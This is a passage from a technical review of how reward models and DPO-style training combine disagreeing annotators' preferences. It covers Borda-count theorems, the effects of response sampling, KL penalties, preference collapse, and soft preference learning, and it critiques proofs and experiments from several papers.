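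Deep networks may not closely follow the two-weight example. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced the result on a similar two-class task, but found that the weight penalty did not restore the effect of importance weighting when one class was much rarer than the other, a case relevant to minority groups.

### Whether a contradiction reveals a hidden group

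Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues infer from their definition that two preferences probably came from people with different hidden contexts if satisfying both would require a much greater penalty. If this inference were reliable, a developer could find hidden groups by raising the penalty and noting which labels the model no longer fit.

The objective, the features and λ* would all be the same if the fourth annotator had meant to choose the polite response and pressed the wrong button. How often the inference is right depends on how common such mistakes are. Suppose 10% of annotators prefer bluntness, the rest prefer politeness, and everyone presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Then 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all labels are genuine bluntness labels and 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% are mistaken ones, so a bluntness label is equally likely to be genuine or a mistake. If only 2% of annotators prefer bluntness, about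 16% of the bluntness labels come from them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues count annotator error as hidden context, so the inference can be defended as worded. But this definition makes it much less useful, since a developer looking for groups wants to know whether the person would make the same choice again. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues are more careful on this point in the first version of their paper, where they say that their intuition assumes "low noise and sufficient regularization".

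The four labels could also come from people who agree completely, since many people want courtesy in a reply to a complaint and frankness in comments on a draft. The two choices differ because of the prompt, which is part of the model's input, so no context is hidden. The preferences appear contradictory only because the model's features barely distinguish the prompts.

The test can also miss real opposition. Suppose one annotator prefers politeness everywhere, another prefers bluntness everywhere, and each labels one of the two pairs. The first row of the table shows that no penalty makes the model contradict either label, however small ε is. With equal numbers, the pulls on w₁ nearly cancel, and even a tiny weight on the second feature makes both margins positive. At ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the margins are only about 0.02 and 0.03, so the model's predictions are close to chance, but it still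 ranks both pairs as labelled. The test detects a lone dissenter more easily than an even split.

Comparing preferences two at a time also misses three-label cycles, in which any two labels are compatible but all three together are not.

A model can satisfy a minority's labels without learning what the minority wants. In the top row of the λ table, the model satisfies the bluntness label, but on a third prompt without the special feature it still favours the polite response by a margin of 2.18. If the fourth annotator prefers bluntness on every prompt, the model has memorised a single choice.

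In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) observed this kind of memorising in image classifiers. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare, and gave the rare groups extra weight. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of new photographs from its worst group. The largest networks classified every training photograph correctly but misclassified more than 60% of new photographs from the worst group. In simulations, larger models did worse on minority groups when the majority was large and the misleading feature was more informative than the true one. This harm disappeared when the groups were equal in size.

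In large models that classify hair colour, a stronger penalty reduced the error on the worst group, though it raised the average error. A penalty has the opposite effect on the bluntness label. A model can classify both blond men and blond women correctly by looking at their hair, and a penalty can push it towards that rule. No single rule satisfies both someone who always wants politeness and someone who always wants bluntness, so a penalty pushes the model towards the majority's rule. The KL penalty can also disadvantage a minority, but it acts through the reference model's probabilities instead of the size of the weights.

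Other data would distinguish these explanations better than a penalty does. If 20 people label the same pair and each has a 5% chance of error, five or more mistakes will occur only about 0.3% of the time, so five dissenting labels are unlikely to all be mistakes. They could still come from people who all find the two responses nearly equal. To rule that out, the developer needs to know who gave which label, and whether the same people dissent together on other pairs. Definition 5 uses none of this information. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues propose an algorithm that looks for contradictions without computing a penalty. It skips a preference as probably contradictory when none of its remaining candidate models passes it.

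### A theorem about each group's best policy

The theoretical case for that method depends on a theorem about Pareto optimality, a standard idea for problems with several objectives. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) gives the usual definition. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and a solution is Pareto-optimal if no other solution dominates it.

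Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues treat each preference as an objective that a policy either passes or fails. By their Theorem 1, if the labels contain no noise, each group's optimal policy is Pareto-optimal on the pooled preferences, among all possible policies. A developer could then look for the groups' best policies among the Pareto-optimal ones without knowing how many groups there were or who belonged to each.

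The paper's formal definition of Pareto optimality differs from the usual one in requiring that a policy pass some preference that no other policy in the comparison passes. No policy can meet this condition when compared with all possible policies, because a tiny change to its probabilities produces another policy that passes the same preferences. The proof uses ordinary dominance, so that is the version to examine.

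The proof is by contradiction. A group's optimal policy passes all of that group's preferences. Suppose it is not Pareto-optimal. Then some rival policy does at least as well on every preference in the pool, including the group's own. According to the proof, the rival would then be the group's optimal policy, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the rival might tie on the group's own preferences and do better on another group's. The politeness example is a counterexample if the three annotators prefer politeness everywhere but labelled only prompt 1, while the fourth prefers bluntness everywhere but labelled only prompt 2. The first group's optimal policy is always polite, so it passes three labels and fails one, while the fourth annotator's is always blunt, so it passes one and fails three. A policy that is polite on prompt 1 and blunt on prompt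 2 passes all four and dominates them both. Neither group's optimal policy is therefore Pareto-optimal, even though nobody made a mistake. The rival is worse for each group on the prompt that group didn't label, but the data don't show this.

The proof's first step does not hold for every optimal policy. A policy that always produces the group's favourite response gives every other response a probability of zero. It therefore fails any preference between the second-best and third-best responses, because neither is more likely. The step works for the kind of optimal policy that Hejna and colleagues use, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Under such a policy, the log-probability of each action is proportional to its advantage, a measure of how good the action is compared with following the policy. The policy then passes all of the group's preferences if the group's members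 also judge behaviour by its total advantage. This guarantee fails if training also keeps the policy close to a reference model that strongly favours the wrong response.

### What would repair it

The simplest condition to add is that every group labels every pair in the pool and has no ties. If the politeness group had also labelled prompt 2 and chosen the polite response, any rival that passed the fourth annotator's label would fail the group's label on the same pair. More generally, whenever a group's optimal policy fails a pooled preference, the group's own label on that pair is the opposite, so any rival that passes the pooled preference must fail the group's label. The theorem then holds, given the assumption about the proof's first step.

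The group's labels can also settle a pair indirectly. If its members prefer a to b and b to c on one prompt, every policy that satisfies both labels must rank a above c, and so violates another group's preference for c over a. But Chen and colleagues found that most public datasets have one rater per pair, or only a combined label, which suggests that developers can rarely count on either kind of coverage.

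A weaker result holds without extra labels. If some policy satisfies all of a group's labels, then at least one Pareto-optimal policy does too. One such policy is any that satisfies the most remaining labels among those that satisfy all of the group's. A policy that dominated it would also satisfy all of the group's labels and would satisfy more of the others, which contradicts the choice of policy.

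In *Few for Many*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a result of the same form for the related problem of covering many objectives with a small set of solutions. At least one optimal set contains only Pareto-optimal solutions, so if the optimal set is unique, all its solutions are Pareto optimal. In both problems, the exceptions come from ties. Emmerich and Deutz give an example in which putting zero weight on one objective allows dominated solutions to tie for the optimum, and they prove that minimising a weighted sum never selects a dominated solution if every weight is positive. Judging a policy by one group's labels alone gives all the other labels zero weight.

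In the counterexample, however, the policy this weaker statement guarantees is the rival. It agrees with every label the politeness group gave but is blunt on prompt 2, where the group would have objected.

Restricting the policies could also preserve the original theorem by excluding the rival. A limit on the size of the weights would do this only if the test for passing a preference also became stricter, because dividing every weight by 100 leaves the signs of the margins unchanged. If passing required a margin of at least 1, then with ε = 0.1 the shortest weights that pass all four labels would be 1 and 20, a vector of length about 20, while the politeness labels alone would need a length of only 1. A limit of 10 would exclude every rival that passed all four labels. With ε = 1, the rival would need a length of only about 2.2, so the same limit would allow it.

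## Theorems about one reward model fitted to everyone

The politeness counterexample depended on gaps in the data, because each group had labelled only one of the two prompts. Theorems about pooled reward models usually rule out such gaps by assuming that annotators compare every pair of responses to a prompt an unlimited number of times. They also usually assume that the model can give each response any score. With missing data and model limitations excluded, the theorems describe how maximising the likelihood resolves the disagreement between annotators.

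### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda count

For a prompt with n responses, let p(a, c) be the share of labels that favour a when annotators compare a with c. There are n(n − 1)/2 of these shares but only n scores, so the scores usually cannot reproduce every share. They can reproduce only one average for each response.

Suppose all pairs are equally common, and the developer subtracts (λ/2) times the sum of squared scores. At the best fit, the slope of the penalised objective in each score is zero, which gives

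λ r(a) + Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c).

Both sums run over all n responses c, and comparing a with itself counts as 1/2. The right-hand side is n times the Borda count of a. If we define f(t) = λt + Σ σ(t − r(c)), the left-hand side is f(r(a)). The function f is the same for every response and increases with t, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

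This is Theorem 3.1 of Siththaranjan and colleagues. The proof here is close to the shorter argument that Halpern and colleagues give for λ = 0. They trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Without a penalty, the theorem applies only when the best fit has finite scores.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that when DPO is trained on unlimited data, the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) also ranks responses by Borda count.

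An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how odd the outcome can be. Annotators always choose the response with the higher utility for them.

| Share of annotators | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Response a has the highest average utility, and 60% of annotators prefer it to each of the others. The fitted model still ranks b first, because b wins 90% of its comparisons with c, while a wins only 60% of its own with c. Solving the equations with λ = 0 gives a 46% predicted probability that an annotator prefers a to b, although 60% do.

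An unpenalised fit can fail to satisfy as many preferences as possible. In this example, ranking the responses a, b, c would satisfy 70% of the labels, but the best fit ranks them b, a, c and satisfies 63%. The shortfall comes from the likelihood alone, since there is no penalty, no shortage of data and no limit on the scores.

### Penalties on scores and penalties on weights

In the proof, the penalty adds λt to f, and this term is the same function for every response. So a larger λ brings the scores closer together without changing their order.

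A penalty on shared weights has no such guarantee. In the example with three politeness labels and one bluntness label, a weight penalty of λ = 0.1 left the bluntness label with a margin of −0.92. If each of the four responses had its own score and the same λ penalised those scores instead, the margin would have been 2.13. It would stay positive at every λ, because the scores on one prompt would not affect those on the other. Shared weights link the two prompts, so the theorem does not cover weight decay.

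### Borda count and average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues compare Borda count with average utility across people, which a developer could learn by fitting annotators' numerical utilities with least squares. Their Theorem 3.2 gives a condition under which the two rankings agree. It treats each person's utility for a response as the population average plus a personal deviation. If the deviations act like equal random noise on every response, meaning that they are independent across responses and identically distributed, then under a mild condition on their distribution the pooled fit ranks responses by average utility.

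The Pell Grant case violates the condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about other content. Borda count reflects little of that difference. When annotators choose without error, a response's Borda count equals its average percentile across their individual rankings, so a student who desperately needs a piece of information can do no more than rank it first.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the gap between average utility and Borda count with three equally common types of reader. Type A gives utilities of 0, 1 and 4 to short, medium and long summaries, type B gives 4, 1 and 0, and type C gives 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each average 1.33. Medium summaries average only 1, and no type strongly wants them, but they have the highest Borda count.

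If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with choice sharpness κ = 1, medium summaries win only narrowly, with a Borda count of 0.502 against 0.499 for the others. At κ = 0.5, medium summaries come last. If everyone always picks the summary they like better, medium wins by 0.611 to 0.444. The readers' tastes do not change between these cases, so the ranking depends on how reliably people choose as well as on what they want.

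Theorem 3.4 of Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that no method can always recover average utility from the same labels. The proof needs only two responses, A and B. Suppose everyone gives A a utility of 0. In one population, half the people give B a utility of 3 and half give it −1, so B is better on average. In another population, the two values are 1 and −3, so B is worse on average. Both populations split 50 to 50 on every comparison, so any method that uses only the labels must give the same answer for both.

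Shirali and colleagues extend this to annotators who make errors, for any continuous model of choice. Their construction multiplies the utilities of any population by 100, then adds enough completely indifferent people that the original population makes up 1% of the total. This leaves the average utilities unchanged but makes almost every label a coin flip. Larger multipliers, with correspondingly more indifferent people, can make the labels arbitrarily uninformative, so no method is guaranteed to beat guessing with any fixed number of labels. Halpern and colleagues note one exception, which is that the averages would be recoverable if the probability of a choice were a linear function of the difference in utility.

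Average utility is a debatable target. Shirali and colleagues argue for it on the ground that comparisons determine each person's utilities only up to an added constant, and that only weighted sums give a ranking unaffected by those constants. They treat the choice of weights as a social and policy question. The units are also a problem, because labels determine only the product of κ and a person's utilities, so an annotator who chooses very consistently can't be distinguished from one who cares a great deal.

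### The incentive to misreport

Social choice theorists, who study voting mathematically, have long known that Borda count rewards insincere votes, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled preference learning has the same problem. In the table above, the model ranks b first, although 60% of annotators love a. Those annotators already favour a in all its comparisons, so they can't raise its score, but they can lower b's by claiming to prefer c to b. If just over 10% of all annotators do this, b's Borda count falls below a's and a wins.

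To do this well, an annotator would need a fair idea of how others were voting, and most contractors label only a small share of the pairs. An organised group with a stake in the outcome would be better placed. Its dishonest labels would also be hard to spot, because they would be on pairs that don't include the response the group is promoting.

### The effect of which responses annotators compare

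A response's Borda count depends on which responses it is compared with. If developers draw responses for comparison from a distribution D, the relevant average is weighted by D, however many labels they collect.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator. Type A assigns utilities of 6, 1 and 4 to three responses, and type B assigns 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. Suppose the first two responses are equally common in the data. DPO ranks the second response highest if the third makes up less than about 3.7% of the sampled responses, and ranks the first highest if the third's share is larger. The ranking changes because labels split almost evenly between the first two responses, with 49.8% favouring the first, but the first is preferred to the third in 57% of labels and the second is preferred to the third in only 52%.

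Near ties are easy to upset, so it matters how common they are. Shirali and colleagues looked for them in Pew Research Center surveys. In one survey, 5,101 people rated on a four-point scale how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers used the share of each group that chose each answer to estimate utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning. With uniform sampling, the third answer on the scale won the Borda count, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between answers changed the Borda winner.

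They chose that question because it shows the effect. Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 (20%) and the top answer in 136. In half of the 306, moving 23% of the probability was enough to change the ranking. The evidence is indirect, because nobody in these surveys compared two answers, and a person's answer about their own next car isn't a judgement of which answer is better for everyone.

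Chen, He and colleagues (2026) worked out when sampling can change how responses are ranked in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They mainly study identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. Under IPO's optimal policy, log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] equals the Borda count divided by β, plus a constant. No fixed sampling distribution guarantees that a response which beats every other by majority vote will rank first. In some cases where majorities form a consistent order, the choice of sampling distribution can put the majority's top response anywhere from first to second-last.

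How responses are sampled cannot change their order if preferences are strongly transitive. This means that if majorities prefer a to b and b to c, the majority preferring a to c is at least as large as either of those. A single Bradley–Terry model always has this property, but a mixture of groups may not. The preferences in the table above violate it, since 90% prefer b to c but only 60% prefer a to c. In that example, a comes first whenever c makes up less than a quarter of the sampled responses.

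Chen, He and colleagues prove that whenever preferences have such a majority winner, some sampling distribution leads the fitted reward model to rank it first. They also prove that suitable distributions sample better responses more often. Developers would need to know a good deal about the preferences to choose such a distribution, though a competent language model will tend to produce better responses more often anyway.

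Paraphrases change the sampling without anyone intending it. Suppose the pool contains one copy each of a, b and c, and the developer adds two rewordings of b that annotators regard as equivalent to it. The share of c drops from a third to a fifth, so a overtakes b for first place. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and others that gives each response less weight the more near-duplicates it has. The ranking then depends on the measure of similarity between responses.

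The earlier result about penalties on scores also fails when responses are sampled unequally. Let a, b and c make up 10%, 80% and 10% of the sampled responses, with the same annotators as before. The Borda counts are now 0.59 for a and 0.53 for b, and a comes first without a penalty. But a appears in few comparisons, so the data pull its score away from zero less strongly, while the penalty pulls equally on all scores. When the log-likelihood is averaged over comparisons, b overtakes a once λ exceeds about 0.045. The repair for near-duplicates avoids this by weighting each response's penalty the same way as its comparisons.

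The effects can build up if each new policy supplies the responses for the next round of labels. Chen, He and colleagues show that repeated IPO can oscillate indefinitely in this setting when preferences form a cycle. When preferences are strongly transitive, the policy can concentrate on the top response, and does so completely if developers also replace the reference model with the latest policy each round. Drawing some responses from a fixed source and making smaller updates both help prevent oscillation.

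### What information about annotators buys

If developers can't learn average utility from anonymous labels, the remedy is to record some information about the annotators. Shirali and colleagues examine how much information developers need.

A small amount already helps. Let m be the average difference in utility between two responses and V the variance of that difference across people. The share of labels favouring the better response is then approximately

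σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. DPO in effect uses only the first term. The second is negative when m is positive, so disagreement brings the share closer to 50%, and DPO mistakes this for a smaller average difference. Correcting the error requires an estimate of V, which no method that minimises an average loss over anonymous labels can reliably provide. Pairs of labels from the same person are enough. If a 50–50 split comes from indifference, one person's two labels on the same comparison will often differ, but if it comes from two opposed camps, they will nearly always match. The corrected method is still an approximation.

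An exact method exists for much richer data, in which one member of every type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO then learns the policy that is best for average utility if it trains only on the pairs where all types agree and multiplies the margin by the number of types. This works because the types' labels are independent, so the odds that all types choose one response over the other are the product of their individual odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that product depends only on the sum of their utility differences.

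In the summary example, the method keeps only the labels on which all three types agree, so it discards most of the data. When the types compare short and medium summaries, they agree about 9% of the time, and 73% of those unanimous labels favour the short one, which has the higher average utility. When they compare short and long summaries, they agree less than 2% of the time.

Theorem 6.2 shows that direct methods cannot avoid this waste. Suppose there are more than three types of annotator and the loss depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference model. Then the loss can be consistent, meaning that training converges to the right policy as the data grow, only if it ignores every pair on which annotators disagree. A developer who wants to use the labels from those pairs has to give up either consistency or direct training. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate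 reward model to each type, averaging the scores and relabelling the data with the result. This uses all the labels, but it requires more training and storage, and the developer must know or infer each annotator's type.

The researchers tested the unanimity method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's prompts and responses, with labels from three simulated annotator types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model agreed with the average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. Unanimous labels also raised DPO's agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. These gains don't account for the method's main drawback, which is that real annotators would produce far fewer usable pairs for the same effort. The researchers avoided this by redrawing the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed.

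### Objections from voting theory and the case for Borda count

Another way to judge a pooled fit is to check it against basic standards for combining votes. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) considers two. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the model must produce that ranking. Borda count satisfies unanimity but fails majority consistency, as the table with a, b and c shows.

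When responses share weights, the fitted model can rank one response below another even if every annotator prefers the first. Ge and colleagues prove this for reward models that are weighted sums of fixed features, and for a broad class of convex losses that includes the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood. The failure is easiest to see with a single annotator and a penalty on the weights, as in this example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). Response a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator's utility is half the first feature plus the second, so they prefer a to c and c to b. With one label on each pair and a penalty of strength λ on the two weights, the best model ranks c below b whenever λ exceeds about 0.015. In both comparisons involving a, the responses differ greatly on the first feature, so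 the model puts most of its limited weight on that feature, which lowers c's score.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain that even without a penalty, disagreement can have the same effect, because opposite labels limit the reward model's weights in the directions people dispute. The model can then rank two responses against a preference that everyone shares, if those responses hardly differ and the disputed comparisons involve larger differences.

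They also show that the problem persists in more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width with bounded weights. However, their examples use more responses as the model becomes more flexible. For any given set of responses, a sufficiently flexible model can score each one independently, which restores Borda count's guarantee of unanimity. Changing the data may be a better remedy than making the model more flexible. If the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the differences between compared responses are equally large, a linear reward model respects unanimity under some further assumptions, though it can still violate majority consistency.

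Many developers keep only the majority's label for each pair. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear model fitted to these labels satisfies majority consistency whenever its features allow the majority ranking. But no linear method that uses only majority labels can guarantee unanimity, because a 51% majority and a 100% majority produce the same label. They propose a voting rule that meets both standards by choosing among the rankings the features allow, but it requires knowing which preferences are unanimous. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear reward models that produced fewer violations of the two standards than the usual fit on synthetic and real data.

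Majority consistency may not be the right requirement. In the table, a is the last choice of 40% of annotators, whereas b is everyone's first or second choice. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and a general-purpose assistant might reasonably do the same. Critics usually complain that Borda count rewards blandness, as with the medium-length summaries. But its insensitivity to strong feelings also has advantages, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Anonymous labels cannot identify average utility, so a developer who has only those labels must accept some substitute. Theorists have bounded how much average utility Borda count can lose in the worst case.

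The argument that a compromise is fair is weaker when the compromise depends on how answers were sampled. It is hard to argue that the fair compromise should change because the developer's model produced more paraphrases of one answer.

### What the theorems assume

The Borda theorem applies to one prompt at a time and requires many labels on many pairs of its responses, which public datasets rarely have. If a response appears in only one comparison with one label, its Borda count is 1 or 0 and doesn't combine different people's preferences. Any balancing between people then has to come from the reward model's weights, which are shared across prompts, and the theorem no longer holds when prompts share weights.

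It also assumes that the same mix of people labels every pair. Anthropic's data doesn't meet this assumption, because the share p(a, c) on any given prompt reflects either helpfulness or harmlessness, not an average over both.

The results about average utility also assume a model of how each person chooses. Theorem 3.2 requires deviations to be alike for every response. The exact method of Shirali and colleagues requires that each annotator follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the developer already know the annotators' types.

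Finally, Borda count determines the order of the scores but not the gaps between them, and a small β magnifies those gaps in the policy. In the table, b's score is only 0.15 above a's, but with β = 0.1 and a reference model that makes the two equally likely, the trained policy produces b 4.3 times as often as a.

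## Theorems about policies and the penalty for leaving the reference model

When people disagree, a pooled fit often gives the disputed responses similar scores, but a policy trained on those scores can still choose one of them almost every time. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer one response to another. An exact fit scores that response higher by log(51/49), or 0.04. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to examine training that maximises the average score with no penalty for leaving the reference model, which is "unregularised" training in the second sense. The resulting policy gives the majority's response every time, because giving the other response at all would lower the average, and it would do the same if the majority were 99%.

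### From shares of annotators to shares of responses

With a KL penalty, the size of the majority matters. Take two responses, y and y′, and let p be the share of annotators who prefer y. An unpenalised fit of the reward model matches this share, so r(y) − r(y′) = log(p/(1 − p)). The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), so its odds are

π(y)/π(y′) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

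*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) writes this as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β), where ∝ means "is proportional to". DPO has the same best policy, so the formula also gives the factor of (7/3)^(1/β) that Chen and colleagues derived for a 70/30 split.

If the reference model makes both responses equally likely, the majority's response makes up the following share of the policy's output.

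| Majority among annotators | No penalty | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 98.2% | 59.9% | 51% |
| 60% | 100% | over 99.99% | 98.3% | 60% |
| 80% | 100% | over 99.99% | 99.9999% | 80% |

At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split among annotators becomes odds of 4^10, or about a million to one. At β = 1, the odds stay at 4 to 1. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1.

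The match at β = 1 is exact only for two responses. For longer lists, Slocum and colleagues assume that a single Bradley–Terry model fits the whole population, an assumption that often fails for a mixture of groups. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators have a as their first choice, 30% have b and 10% have c, but b has the highest Borda count. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability and β = 1, the policy gives 40% probability to a, 46% to b and 14% to c. Changing β makes the policy more or less concentrated, but b remains more likely than a.

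These figures describe the best policy under each objective, but training that stops early leaves the policy closer to the reference model. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias, but argue that it can't remove the bias entirely because the training target is itself biased.

### Whether the KL penalty harms or protects minorities

Researchers describe the penalty's effect on minority views in opposite ways. Slocum and colleagues identify it as a cause of lost diversity, and Xiao and colleagues attribute a bias in the policy to it. Raheja and Pochhi write that the penalty maintains diversity and that removing it leads to collapse, but they also write in their introduction that penalties that are too strong cause collapse.

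The disagreement mostly disappears once one splits the penalty into two parts:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref).

The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y) over the policy's responses, and it is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the same responses, and it is high when the policy produces text to which the reference model assigns low probability.

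Only the entropy part keeps the policy from always giving the same response. With the cross-entropy part alone, the objective would be the average of r(y) + β log π_ref(y), and the best policy would again always give the response with the highest value. The cross-entropy part affects which response that is, and it can favour the majority's or the minority's. For an 80/20 split, the policy's odds of giving the majority's response are as follows.

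| Reference model | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1,048,576 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Favours the majority's response 99 to 1 | 104 million to 1 | 396 to 1 | 114 to 1 |
| Favours the minority's response 99 to 1 | 10,592 to 1 | 1 to 25 | 1 to 86 |

All of these policies give the minority's response more often than a policy trained with no penalty, so in that sense Raheja and Pochhi are right. But a larger β also moves the odds towards the reference model's, so if that model strongly favours the majority's response, no value of β brings the policy's odds near 4 to 1. Xiao and colleagues point out that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't help, because the reference probabilities still multiply the result.

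In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, a reference model that gives one of two responses nearly all the probability leads the trained policy to do the same, almost regardless of what annotators prefer. Raheja and Pochhi credit them with the term but apply it to training without the penalty. To see how common lopsided reference models are, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models' relative probabilities for the two responses clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward models' were more evenly spread.

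They suspect that length explains much of this. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), so longer responses are usually far less likely. If each token has a probability of about one half, adding 20 tokens makes a response about a million times less likely. The measurement is therefore weak evidence that opinions disappear. People can word the same opinion in many ways, so a policy may express a minority's view quite often even though each text expressing it is rare.

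### Soft preference learning

Since the two parts of the penalty do different things, a developer can set their strengths separately. Slocum and colleagues call this soft preference learning. The policy maximises

average reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref),

and for two responses the best policy has odds of

(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′))^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α).

Setting α = β gives the ordinary KL penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, an 80/20 split and an even reference model give odds of 4 to 1. A reference model that favours one side by 99 to 1 multiplies or divides those odds by only 99^0.1, or about 1.6, so the final odds are 6.3 to 1 if it favours the majority and 2.5 to 1 if it favours the minority. Another version skips the reward model, like DPO, and uses a margin of α log[π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)] − β log[π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻)].

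The best policy under soft preference learning is the DPO policy with every response's probability raised to the power β/α and rescaled. This resembles temperature, a common setting that makes a model's output more random. But temperature flattens the distribution over each token separately, so errors accumulate over a long text. Soft preference learning flattens the distribution over whole responses and keeps their ranking by probability the same.

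Slocum and colleagues tested soft preference learning on Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons with β = 0.1 and α between 0.1 and 1.1. They plotted three measures of quality against three measures of diversity. In all nine combinations, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature, and in six it beat every other sampling method they tried.

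In mathematics, variety helped only on hard problems. Soft preference learning produced at least one correct answer in 128 attempts for 58.3% of the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 54.1% for DPO at a slightly raised temperature and 48.8% for standard DPO. On medium questions standard DPO did best, with 85.3% against 81.1%. The advantage on hard questions was less clear with min-p sampling, which discards very unlikely tokens. DPO then did best on the hard GSM8K questions, and soft preference learning did best on the hard questions from MATH, a more difficult set.

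The experiment closest to the question of minority views used 60 political statements, with 32 responses to each. The stances in those responses varied more at α = 2β than under standard DPO. Slocum and colleagues did not compare the mix of stances with the views of any population, so the result is evidence of greater variety but not of proportional representation.

They also found that the method worked best with α somewhere between β and 1, short of full proportionality. They suggest label noise as one reason. If the dissenting labels in an 80/20 split are all mistakes, a proportional policy gives everyone the worse response a fifth of the time. A small α would correct this error but would equally suppress a real 20% minority.

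### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues address the same problem by first choosing the desired policy and then deriving the penalty that produces it. They call a policy preference matching if π(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(y′)), where the sum is over all responses. For two responses, such a policy reproduces the annotators' odds of preferring one to the other.

They then look for a function R of the policy's own probability which, when added to the reward, makes that policy the best one. At the optimum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every response. Under the matching policy, r equals log π plus a constant. The derivative of πR(π) must therefore equal −log π plus a constant, and integrating gives

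R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add only constants to the average, so they don't affect which policy is best. The remaining term is −log π, whose average is the entropy. Preference matching is therefore soft preference learning with α = 1 and β = 0, and no other function of the policy's probability has the same effect.

In practice, removing the reference model entirely can make the policy generate gibberish, because almost all possible strings of tokens are gibberish and the reward model has not learned to score them low enough. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model faces at each token. For OPT-1.3B, it rose from about 7 under the KL penalty to 2,344 under pure preference matching. Some outputs from Llama-2-7B repeated one word over and over.

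Conditional preference matching made the output readable again. It applies the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold, and the ordinary KL penalty to the rest. A minority's preferred response therefore benefits only if its reference probability is above that threshold.

They measured success by the divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's. With β = 1, this divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.17 to 0.89 for OPT-1.3B. The larger improvement they report for OPT, 41%, comes from β = 0.1. In these experiments they divide the reward by β before matching it, so at β = 0.1 the target is ten times the fitted reward, and an 80/20 split would again become odds of about a million to one. Only the runs with β = 1 test whether a policy reproduces the shares that the reward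 model has learned, and they don't test whether those shares match the annotators'.

The method also had side effects. For Llama-2-7B with β = 1, the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the added term is supposed to raise it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the policy may have concentrated on responses above the threshold.

### Unanimous pairs and identity preference optimisation

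Fisch and colleagues proved that β can't limit DPO's margins on unanimous pairs. This follows from the formula for the policy's odds, because p/(1 − p) is infinite on such a pair, and so is any positive power of it. A single dissenting label makes the optimal odds finite, but with 999 labels against one and β = 0.1 they are still about 10^30 to 1.

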